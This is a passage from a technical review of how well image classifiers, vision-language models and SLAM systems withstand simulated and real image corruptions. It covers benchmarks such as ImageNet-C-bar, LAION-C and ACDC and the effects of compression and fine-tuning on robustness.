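They also proved that, for idealised versions of both methods, the classifier's expected error on future corruptions approaches zero as the training data grows. The proof covers two-class problems that some setting of the classifier can solve perfectly. It assumes what they call corruption coverage, which means that every set of corruptions that can occur in use has some chance of occurring in training, and that no training corruption changes the correct label.

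A developer would mostly want to know whether that assumption holds. Calian and colleagues measured how closely two of their image networks can reproduce the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. This is a sensible check, but it works only for corruptions that somebody has already thought of. Calian and colleagues also analyse what happens when coverage is inexact, but a developer cannot measure how inexact it is for an unknown corruption.

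### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test how much of the progress on ImageNet-C would carry over to different corruptions.

They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and effects that hide part of the picture. Each corruption had ten strengths, and people could still make out the image at all of them. They then assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks, each containing ten types of corruption. To match the difficulty of ImageNet-C, they kept only the candidates on which a network with standard training had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.

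For each candidate they calculated its distance from ImageNet-C:

distance = average over new types c of [ minimum over ImageNet-C types c′ of ‖f(c) − f(c′)‖ ]

The function f gives the same feature-space positions as in the minimal sample distance. Because the distance is a minimum, a new corruption type counts as distant only if it is far from everything in ImageNet-C. They repeated the procedure five times and kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance: blue-noise specks, plasma noise, a checkerboard, concentric sine waves, waves of a single frequency, brown noise, Perlin noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, which warps a picture as rippling water does. They settled the selection method before looking at any augmentation's results, so they could not have picked types because a particular augmentation did badly on them.

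All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. The gains are percentage points below the baseline, which had only standard cropping and flipping.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
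| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruption types, but some lost much more of their gain than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On C-bar, which contains the new types, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about 12%. That put Patch Gaussian behind AutoAugment, which had been much weaker on ImageNet-C.

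The ranking changes because ImageNet-C contains more noise-like corruptions than C-bar. Three of the 15 types in ImageNet-C are pixel noise, and glass blur acts much like noise, so a method that produces only noise scores well there. AugMix and DeepAugment produce more kinds of change, so their images are more likely to resemble a corruption in either set.

Mintun and colleagues' tests of five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation are good evidence that C-bar isn't simply harder in some way the matching missed. On C-bar, error fell by two to three and a half points for three of the models and rose by about a point or less for the other two. The results for ANT and DeepAugment are a little less secure than the rest, because they come from single networks that other teams had trained with different settings.

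### Which corruptions produce the gains

The averages on C-bar depend heavily on a few corruption types. Every method helped against the blue-noise specks, which the distance measure misjudged. AutoAugment had the lowest error on the checkerboard, perhaps because its shifts and rotations leave empty areas in the picture. Mintun and colleagues calculate that without these two types, the baseline has an error of 57.4%, AutoAugment 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, so AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian lose almost all of their advantage. AugMix has an error of 54.3%.

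Their results for individual types allow further calculation. DeepAugment with AugMix still has an average error of 49.8% on the remaining eight types, well below the baseline. But half of that advantage comes from the single-frequency waves, on which error fell from 79.0% to 48.0%. On the six types that remain without either wave pattern, AugMix's average error is less than one point lower than the baseline's, and that of DeepAugment with AugMix is about two and a half points lower. Much larger gains were possible, since the baseline's average error on these six types is 49%, while a similar network gets only about 24% of clean photographs wrong.

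The six-type figures show how much the result depends on which corruption types happen to be included, but they are not a fairer estimate than the full average. Leaving out the types on which a method does best always makes it look worse, and doing so would also shrink the gains on ImageNet-C.

No method helped much on the harder of the two sparkle corruptions, where the baseline's error was 76.7% and the best method's was 74.3%. On the checkerboard, the ANT network did worse than the baseline, with an error of 56.9% against 49.4%. This fits the poor result Laugros and colleagues got for such a network under obstruction.

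Mintun and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version of C-bar, on which more of the gains remained. AugMix cut the error from 27.0% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the dissimilar types, keeping about 70% of its gain. Patch Gaussian kept about a third. One of the new types was transverse chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that appear when a lens focuses different colours in slightly different places. AugMix lowered the error on this type from 42.9% to 19.2%, but Patch Gaussian raised it to 59.5%. A developer who had chosen Patch Gaussian for its score on CIFAR-10-C would have made the classifier worse on images from a camera with that defect.

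Still, the broadest methods beat the baseline on corruptions chosen to differ from those in the benchmark their designers had used. Mintun and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, because adding dissimilar transformations does little harm, so more can be added to a mixture to cover more kinds of corruption.

It is unclear how well these results apply to cars, because C-bar includes corruptions such as concentric sine waves, which are unlikely to appear on a windscreen camera. C-bar provides evidence about unfamiliar changes in general, and a method could do badly on it but well in sleet, or the reverse.

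### Treating corruption types as a dataset

ImageNet-C's rule against training on its 15 corruption types prevents the most obvious form of cheating, but researchers can still try many augmentations and publish the one with the best score. Over time, this slowly fits the methods to those 15 types.

Mintun and colleagues propose treating this as an ordinary learning problem, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruption types as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, standard practice in machine learning would be to choose between methods on a validation set and keep a separate test set for the final score.

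They propose that researchers do the same with types of corruption, tuning a method on one group of types and then reporting its error on a second, dissimilar group. Both groups would use the same photographs, because the purpose is to test the method on new corruptions, not new pictures.

ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruption types for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the other 15 for those to count as unknown. An engineer could tune and test on dissimilar corruptions without a new benchmark, for example by tuning on noise and blur and keeping lens dirt and glare for the final test.

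The proposal has limits. A published test set loses value as researchers begin to choose methods by their scores on it, and C-bar has been public since 2021. Its ten corruption types are also a small sample of what can happen to a camera, so they can support only limited conclusions in a safety case. Deciding which corruptions count as dissimilar still needs human judgement, because the distance measure got the blue-noise specks wrong.

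### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers vary in how much their test corruptions differ from the training ones. *BIRD*, for instance, tested only on corruptions closely related to the training types. Two other teams report results on C-bar.

Yang and colleagues tested *Suppress and Diversify*, their method of selecting stable features early in training, on ImageNet-C and C-bar. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) without the method and then with it.

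| Training | ImageNet-C | C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Mixup | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |
| ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 |

TrivialAugment applies randomly selected transformations, and the modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. In all five rows, the new method improved results on ImageNet-C, by 2.6 to 5.0 points. On C-bar it helped by about one point at most, and it made results slightly worse with AugMix and TrivialAugment. For AugMix, the paper's summary score, which averages four benchmarks, improved by 2.5 points even though the C-bar result got worse. The pattern doesn't hold for every network, since on VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16, the method improved results on C-bar more than on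 ImageNet-C.

In the "without" figures, AugMix lowered mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on C-bar, so its gain did not shrink. Mixup also gained more on C-bar than on ImageNet-C. However, both AugMix gains were far smaller than the 12-point gain in the original AugMix paper, which suggests that training details matter a great deal.

Siedel and colleagues found something similar in their 2025 work on synthetic images. Combining Mixup with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, raised accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10-C and by nearly 10 on the dissimilar types. This may be because both methods add foreign content to an image, as do the lines, specks and checkerboards of C-bar. If so, C-bar is dissimilar to ImageNet-C but fairly similar to some augmentations, and a good score on it doesn't always mean that a method protects against unknown corruptions.

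The paper's own method adds images from a generative model, repaints some of the real and generated images in the style of paintings, and applies TrivialAugment. Some experiments also add noise, but only of types that appear in neither benchmark. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the method gave the following accuracies.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C types | C-bar types |
|---|---|---|---|
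| Baseline | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Generated images only | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| Full method | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

These results are the best of three runs, so they slightly overstate typical performance. The full method improved accuracy by 25 points on the familiar benchmark and 14 on the dissimilar one, much more than AugMix did on either. More variety does not always help, since adding Mixup and CutMix to the full method lowered accuracy on the ImageNet-C types by 2.7 points.

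The generated images alone added almost 9 points on both benchmarks. Repainting and TrivialAugment then added 16 points on the ImageNet-C types but only 5 on the C-bar types. The generated images were not corrupted. They made the network better at recognising objects in general, and that improvement carried over in full to the C-bar types. They also brought in outside information, because the generative model had learned from the much larger ImageNet collection.

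## Do large models trained on web images still have this problem?

Large models trained on web images handle common corruptions far better than the networks of 2018, and the best of them also handle some very unusual ones. They still fail badly on certain image changes, and compressing or fine-tuning a model can make it less robust.

Training on web images has also made it harder to tell which corruptions a model has seen. ImageNet-C was meant for models trained on ImageNet, where developers largely control which corruptions appear in training. Web-scale models learn from collections such as LAION, whose largest version contains more than five billion lightly filtered pictures from the internet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a 400-million-image version of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and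 digital damage. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because it generalises or because it has seen those corruptions before.

Large models trained on web images score well on corrupted images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a mean corruption error of 19.6% for its largest model, which learned from images without labels, and 30.0% for SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet scored 76.7%.

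### Corruptions that are rare on the web

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs per category. This produced more than 130,000 test images.

They tested 58 vision models, and ran two chat models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of 48,000 images. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials in a dark laboratory, where they saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

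| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
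| Geometric Shapes | Adds 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | Adds 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

The best model overall was EVA-G, a very large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, while the average person scored 47.0%.

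### How unfamiliar are the images?

Li and colleagues give evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. Their search found ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION. LAION-C also proved harder for modern models, which nearly all did well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but had lower and widely varying scores on LAION-C.

The third is a measured distance, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean m and covariance S of those features in two collections:

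FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½ )

The distance is zero when the means and covariances match. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Part of both figures presumably comes from ordinary differences between ImageNet and LAION photographs, so the difference between the two figures matters more than their absolute values.

The difficulty of LAION-C is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to models trained on web images. Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that models handled well in early tests, so LAION-C would be hard for models even if its distortions were common online. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, so it is safer to call these distortions rare than unseen.

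A test can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. To check whether this had happened, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, so most of the distorted images still contain enough information to answer. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

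Training on the exact distortion still helped a model that had already learned from two billion web images, adding 35 points on Mosaic and 43 on Stickers. The model was tested on the same distortions it was trained on, so the result does not show whether the gain transfers to a seventh distortion.

### What the comparison with people shows

In the 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on eight kinds of image still scored close to chance on a ninth. On LAION-C, the best models beat the best person on four distortions, practically tied on Glitched and lost only on Mosaic, which shows that the earlier failure isn't a fixed limit of neural networks.

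The comparison slightly favours the models. Each person saw only two distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six, while the best model is the best of 58. People also had a time limit. But the models' lead of 35 to 41 points on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes is too large for these differences to explain easily.

At its highest strength, Stickers covers about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models get the right answer by using what remains of the background. That would not help on the road. Water in the background suggests that an object is a boat, but the trees behind a traffic sign give almost no information about whether it is a stop sign or a yield sign.

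People and models also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone gives 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% agreement. If they agree on 76% of images, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Between people and models, κ ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, so an engineer can't reliably judge by eye which corrupted images a model will get wrong.

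### Exposure or generalisation?

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP, an early large model trained on images and captions from the web, did well on natural changes in images but not on the benchmark's other robustness tests. The paper suggests that CLIP's training data may have contained pictures similar to the natural test images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested that suspicion by removing training images that resembled the test sets and retraining CLIP. According to *Feature contamination* (2024), the model kept a large part of its robustness. This is better evidence than a high benchmark score, but the experiment removed images with similar content. An equivalent test for corruption would remove blurred, noisy and foggy images from the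 training data.

Models can also score well on LAION-C without web-scale data. A mid-sized vision transformer trained with strong augmentation on ImageNet-21K, a curated collection of 14 million images, scored 47.1%. This matched the average person's score and beat the 36.4% scored by a similar-sized model trained on LAION. The LAION model divided its images into coarser patches, which may explain some of the gap.

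### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 types of image change, many at three severities, for a total of 133 conditions. The main results below come from nine of the models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

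Most mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one point. But mild glass blur reduced it by about eight points on average, far more than the 1.6 points lost to severe darkening. Upsampling artefacts and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models depend on the arrangement of small image patches, which these changes disturb but noise and compression mostly preserve.

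Flipping the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, but this isn't clearly a corruption in the sense used here, because a flip can change the correct answer when a question asks what is above or to the left of something.

Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 3.8% of the conditions, while InternVL3.5 with 14 billion did so in 9.0%.

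A language model can sometimes answer from the text alone, which makes accuracy harder to interpret, so Saxena and colleagues also asked every question with the image removed. Including the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. They then divided the accuracy lost to a corruption by this gain. On MMBench, the strongest upsampling removed 65.6% of the gain. On MMMU-Pro, corruption slightly improved the average score of the smallest Qwen model, which suggests that the model made little use of the images.

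Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found something similar in 13 models. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers switched to right ones, while the models' answer probabilities became less reliable. They selected questions whose answers were sensitive to corruption, so the study is weak evidence of how often this happens.

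Ordinary classifiers can also lose confidence without losing accuracy. Suppose a car acts on a classification only when the model's confidence is at least 80%. If fog lowers the confidence in a correct "stop" from 90% to 60%, accuracy stays the same but the car no longer acts on the sign. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the model's output on each image with its output on the corrupted version to catch such cases, in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*.

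Researchers also used synthetic corruption to predict which images would be misclassified when a camera rephotographed them from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, including image-text models, they ranked correctly classified images by the average probability of the true class under corruption. The 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% on mild print photographs. When images were ranked by confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. So synthetic corruptions can still help find weak points in models that may have seen similar corruptions in training.

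### Do small models keep the gains?

A car or drone often can't run the largest models, and smaller ones lose more accuracy under unfamiliar corruption than their scores on clean images suggest. Two ConvNeXt networks pretrained on LAION scored 88.6% and 87.6% on clean ImageNet, but on LAION-C the larger scored 54.8% and the smaller 42.3%. Their later training differed somewhat, so size may not explain the whole gap.

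*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, that were fine-tuned on adversarial perturbations and then tested on clean images, three kinds of attack and a set of common corruptions. Larger networks generally did better. The average rank correlation between results on different kinds of test was 0.85 among the large networks and 0.61 among the small ones, so a good result on one test is weaker evidence about the others when the network is small. Design also mattered. The best small network, which combined convolution with transformer attention layers, ranked 18th of 80 combinations of network and training loss.

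Developers also shrink finished models by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, from 32 bits to four. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on clean images, but by 4.3 points under the strongest Gaussian noise and 5.6 under the strongest contrast change. A small add-on trained without corrupted images recovered nearly half of the loss under contrast change but only a tenth of the loss under noise.

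*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (da Silva and dos Santos Neto, 2025) found that some ways of compressing networks preserved or even improved their robustness on CIFAR images. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models under 23 types of corruption. Reducing the models' numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits hardly changed the results, but reducing it to eight bits made some models more robust and others less. The eight-bit versions also ranked differently from the full-precision ones, so testing only at full precision may not identify the best eight-bit model to install.

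These studies show that compression can change robustness. But few of the models they tested had web-scale training, so the results don't show how much of a web-scale model's advantage remains after compression.

### Does fine-tuning erode robustness?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can remove much of the robustness that a model gained from web images. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision transformers that had the same design but were first trained on different data. All had already learned the ImageNet classes before the team fine-tuned each one on ImageNet's validation photographs.

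| Initial training data | ImageNet-C accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, strong augmentation | 56.0% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet-21K, strong augmentation | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| OpenAI's 400 million web images | 62.6% | 45.7% |
| LAION's two billion web images | 63.0% | 41.8% |

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those validation photographs, so every model had trained on the clean versions of its test images. This probably explains some of the gains in the first two rows, and it makes the losses in the last two more surprising.

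Much of the drop came from the fine-tuning settings. The LAION model lost an average of 38.1 points on the other test sets across eight fine-tuning datasets, but only 4.8 with a different optimiser and a much smaller step size. Models trained on web images were still the least robust of the group with these new settings.

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on photographs of 196 types of car. The LAION model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 2.9% on ImageNet-C and from 66.6% to 6.8% on clean ImageNet, so it had mostly lost the ability to recognise the ImageNet classes even in clean images. The experiment did not measure how well the model recognises cars in corrupted photographs, which a developer building a car classifier would need to know.

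Changing fewer weights often limits the loss. When Hwang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the LAION model, it lost 2.0 points on average, although this method tends to learn the new task less well. Another option is to blend the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

This reduced the average loss from 38.1 to 21.6 points. A third method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) found that LoRA kept models more robust than full fine-tuning did in a different task, detecting manipulated images. Hwang and colleagues' LAION model lost only 3.6 points with LoRA. But a CLIP version that had not first learned the ImageNet classes lost 52.5 points with LoRA, compared with 37.4 with full fine-tuning. A method that preserves robustness in one model can greatly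 reduce it in a similar one, so developers need to repeat corruption tests after fine-tuning.

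## Does robustness to simulated corruption carry over to real weather and dirty lenses?

Robustness to simulated corruption only partly carries over to real images. Models that handle simulated blur or snow better also tend to handle real blur or snow better, but the gains on real blur are smaller. Performance on the standard simulations of fog and darkness is a poor predictor of performance in real fog and at night.

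### What simulation leaves out

Most corruption benchmarks apply the same filter across the whole picture, but the effect of real weather depends on the scene. In the dense fog of the stop-sign example, an object 5 metres away keeps 74% of its own colour, one at 25 metres keeps 22% and one at 50 metres keeps 5%. A uniform filter that keeps 22% everywhere obscures nearby objects too much and distant ones far too little. Real motion blur also varies with distance, because nearby objects move further across the image.

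A raindrop on the lens acts as a small extra lens and distorts the scene behind it. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which a network still detected a bus behind a water drop but labelled the road there badly. Mud can block the view completely, and it tends to dry in place, so it hides the same part of the image in frame after frame.

Real conditions also combine several effects, whereas ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time. On a wet evening, a camera's images may show sensor noise, headlight glare, drops on the lens and motion blur from a longer exposure all at once.

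### Corruptions that use depth

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the scene's three-dimensional shape. Their fog thickens with distance, and their added lights cast shadows. To imitate a camera focused at one distance, they split the scene into layers by depth, keep one layer sharp, blur the others according to their distance from it, and recombine them. This takes 0.87 seconds for 128 images on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform blur.

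Ordinary photographs don't record distances, but a second network can estimate them. Kar and colleagues corrupted the same images once with estimated distances and once with true ones, and the resulting errors had a correlation of 0.79.

They then tested whether depth-aware corruptions are useful in training. The task was to estimate which way each visible surface faces. The first three columns of results give the average error multiplied by 100, and the last gives the error in the angle.

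| Corruptions in training | Uniform corruptions | Depth-aware corruptions | Focus effects from commercial software | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.4° |
| Uniform | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.7° |
| Uniform and depth-aware | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.7° |

Training on uniform corruptions lowered the error on depth-aware ones by only 3%, and adding depth-aware corruptions to the training lowered it by another 9%. The gain on the commercial focus effects was large, but the training had included similar changes of focus. Those effects are also simulated, although people often make them by hand and at some expense. Kar and colleagues give only visual examples for real corrupted photographs and videos, so their measurements show that depth matters but not how much of the gain would remain with a real camera.

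Using depth-aware corruptions also changes how augmentation methods compare. Adversarial noise training scores better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two perform about equally on ImageNet photographs with the depth-aware corruptions.

### Why two studies disagreed about real images

In 2020, two large studies reached opposite conclusions about whether gains on simulated corruption carry over to real images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues, tested 204 ImageNet models on simulated changes and on seven sets of unaltered images, and found little or no carry-over.

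They objected that earlier work often mistook better general accuracy for robustness, so they measured effective robustness:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new images − β(accuracy of f on the standard test)

Here β is the accuracy on the new images expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the standard test. Suppose ordinary models that get 80% on the standard test get 70% on the new images. A model that gets 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new images then has an effective robustness of 3 points. If ordinary models that get 85% on the standard test get 76% on the new images, a model with those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats the first model on both tests.

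One of the seven sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness to simulated corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Some models trained on far more data lost less accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the best of them only reduced the loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

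However, none of the seven sets covered weather or dirt. They contained newly collected photographs, objects in unusual scenes, video frames, and pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. These sets mostly change what the images show, and a model that is good at recognising objects in fog may be no better at recognising an unusual chair.

Hendrycks and colleagues included a test much closer to corruption in the study that introduced DeepAugment. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes and the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table compares ResNet-50 error rates on these photographs with the average over ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs.

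| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The combined method lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur, so roughly a third of the gain carried over. Better general accuracy can't explain the improvement on real blur, because the method's error on clean ImageNet images was slightly higher than the standard network's (24.2% compared with 23.9%). The objection raised by Taori and colleagues therefore doesn't hold here, at least for blur.

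Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong. The methods ranked in almost the same order on the simulated test as on real blurry photographs, but they helped much less on the real ones. The real photographs also had no sharp copies to compare against, so they may have been hard for reasons other than blur.

The gains nearly disappeared when the content of the images changed. A network trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the error to 55.4%, but DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. In a test on clothing, deleting random rectangles from the training images raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. This suggests that deleting rectangles may not help much with mud on a lens, although a garment hidden by a person's arm isn't quite the same problem.

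To reconcile the two studies, Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the real change and the simulated one look similar to a network. They did not test this on real corruptions, but it fits the results. Simulated blur has a lot in common with real blur, but nothing in AugMix resembles a French shopfront. The studies' results also agree more than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix on the rival study's paintings, toys and other renditions.

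### Do simulated tests predict results in real weather?

Researchers can test this directly on *ACDC* (2021), a set of road scenes recorded in fog, rain, snow and at night, with a class label for every pixel. Even with labelled training data, the best network reached only 75.0% overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 80.4% on Cityscapes, which contains road scenes in normal conditions. Most methods that used unlabelled images to adapt a normal-weather model improved it little or not at all.

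In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) scored many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, using real images from ACDC and Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's simulated corruptions at severity 3. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that the simulated scores predicted the real ones perfectly, up to a change of scale.

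| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow was a good predictor of performance in real snow, even though the two don't look much alike to a person. Simulated fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog, worse than pictures of frost laid over the image. The weak result for night is unsurprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

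The fog and night results from Agnihotri and colleagues are a good reason to collect real images in bad weather, although the team concludes from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to. A developer who used the fog filter to choose between two networks for a foggy road would learn very little about which was better. Even a high correlation only helps to rank networks, not to predict how many mistakes any of them will make in real snow.

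### The same question for a moving camera

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) studies simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which software works out a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. Each position estimate depends on earlier ones, so small errors can add up.

None of the three systems compared had extra training on corrupted images. ORB-SLAM2 uses hand-written rules to find distinctive points, which it then follows. DPVO follows small image patches with a neural network and corrects only the recent part of the estimated path. DROID-SLAM uses a neural network to match images densely and can correct the whole path.

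The team made 115 corrupted versions of one drive from KITTI, a standard collection of driving videos. They used 13 uniform filters, seven corruptions based on depth or the physics of cameras, and three combinations, each at five severities. They aligned each estimated path with the true path and measured the error between them in metres.

The ranking of the two learned systems depended on the type of corruption. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with uniform filters, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons with the more physical corruptions and in 14 of 15 with combinations.

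The systems also failed in different ways. ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with uniform filters. The learned systems always returned a path, but under the physical and combined corruptions it was often wrong by more than 100 metres. A car can switch to another sensor when its position is missing, but a wrong position may go unnoticed.

Thomas and colleagues then ran both learned systems on real recordings from 4Seasons, a dataset of drives in different weather and light. The table shows which system was more accurate and by how much. The simulated results are averages over the five severity levels.

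| Real condition | Simulated stand-in | Result in simulation | Result in real recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Winter | Fog with changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Evening | Changed brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that structured simulations of rain and fog preserve the ordering found in real conditions, but that a simple simulation of evening light does not. They point out that changing brightness and contrast does not reproduce headlights, automatic exposure, uneven light or camera-specific noise.

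The evidence that robustness to simulated corruption carries over to real conditions is thin. With only two systems to rank, random guessing would match the ranking in at least two of three conditions half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the simulated one, and the ranking of the two systems changed between routes even on clean KITTI videos. Each condition had only one run.

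The evening result also doesn't support the idea that more physically realistic corruptions always predict better. The plain brightness and contrast filters each favoured DPVO at every severity, matching the real evening result. The more physically realistic simulation of low light favoured DROID-SLAM, as did the combination.

Stronger simulated corruption didn't always make the task harder. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as the simulated rain became heavier. The evidence that the choice of simulation can change which system looks best is much stronger than the evidence for any rule about which simulation to trust.

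### Training on simulated fog and testing in real fog

The comparisons on ACDC and 4Seasons show whether simulated tests predict real results, not whether training on simulated weather protects a model. The most direct evidence on training comes from work on fog.

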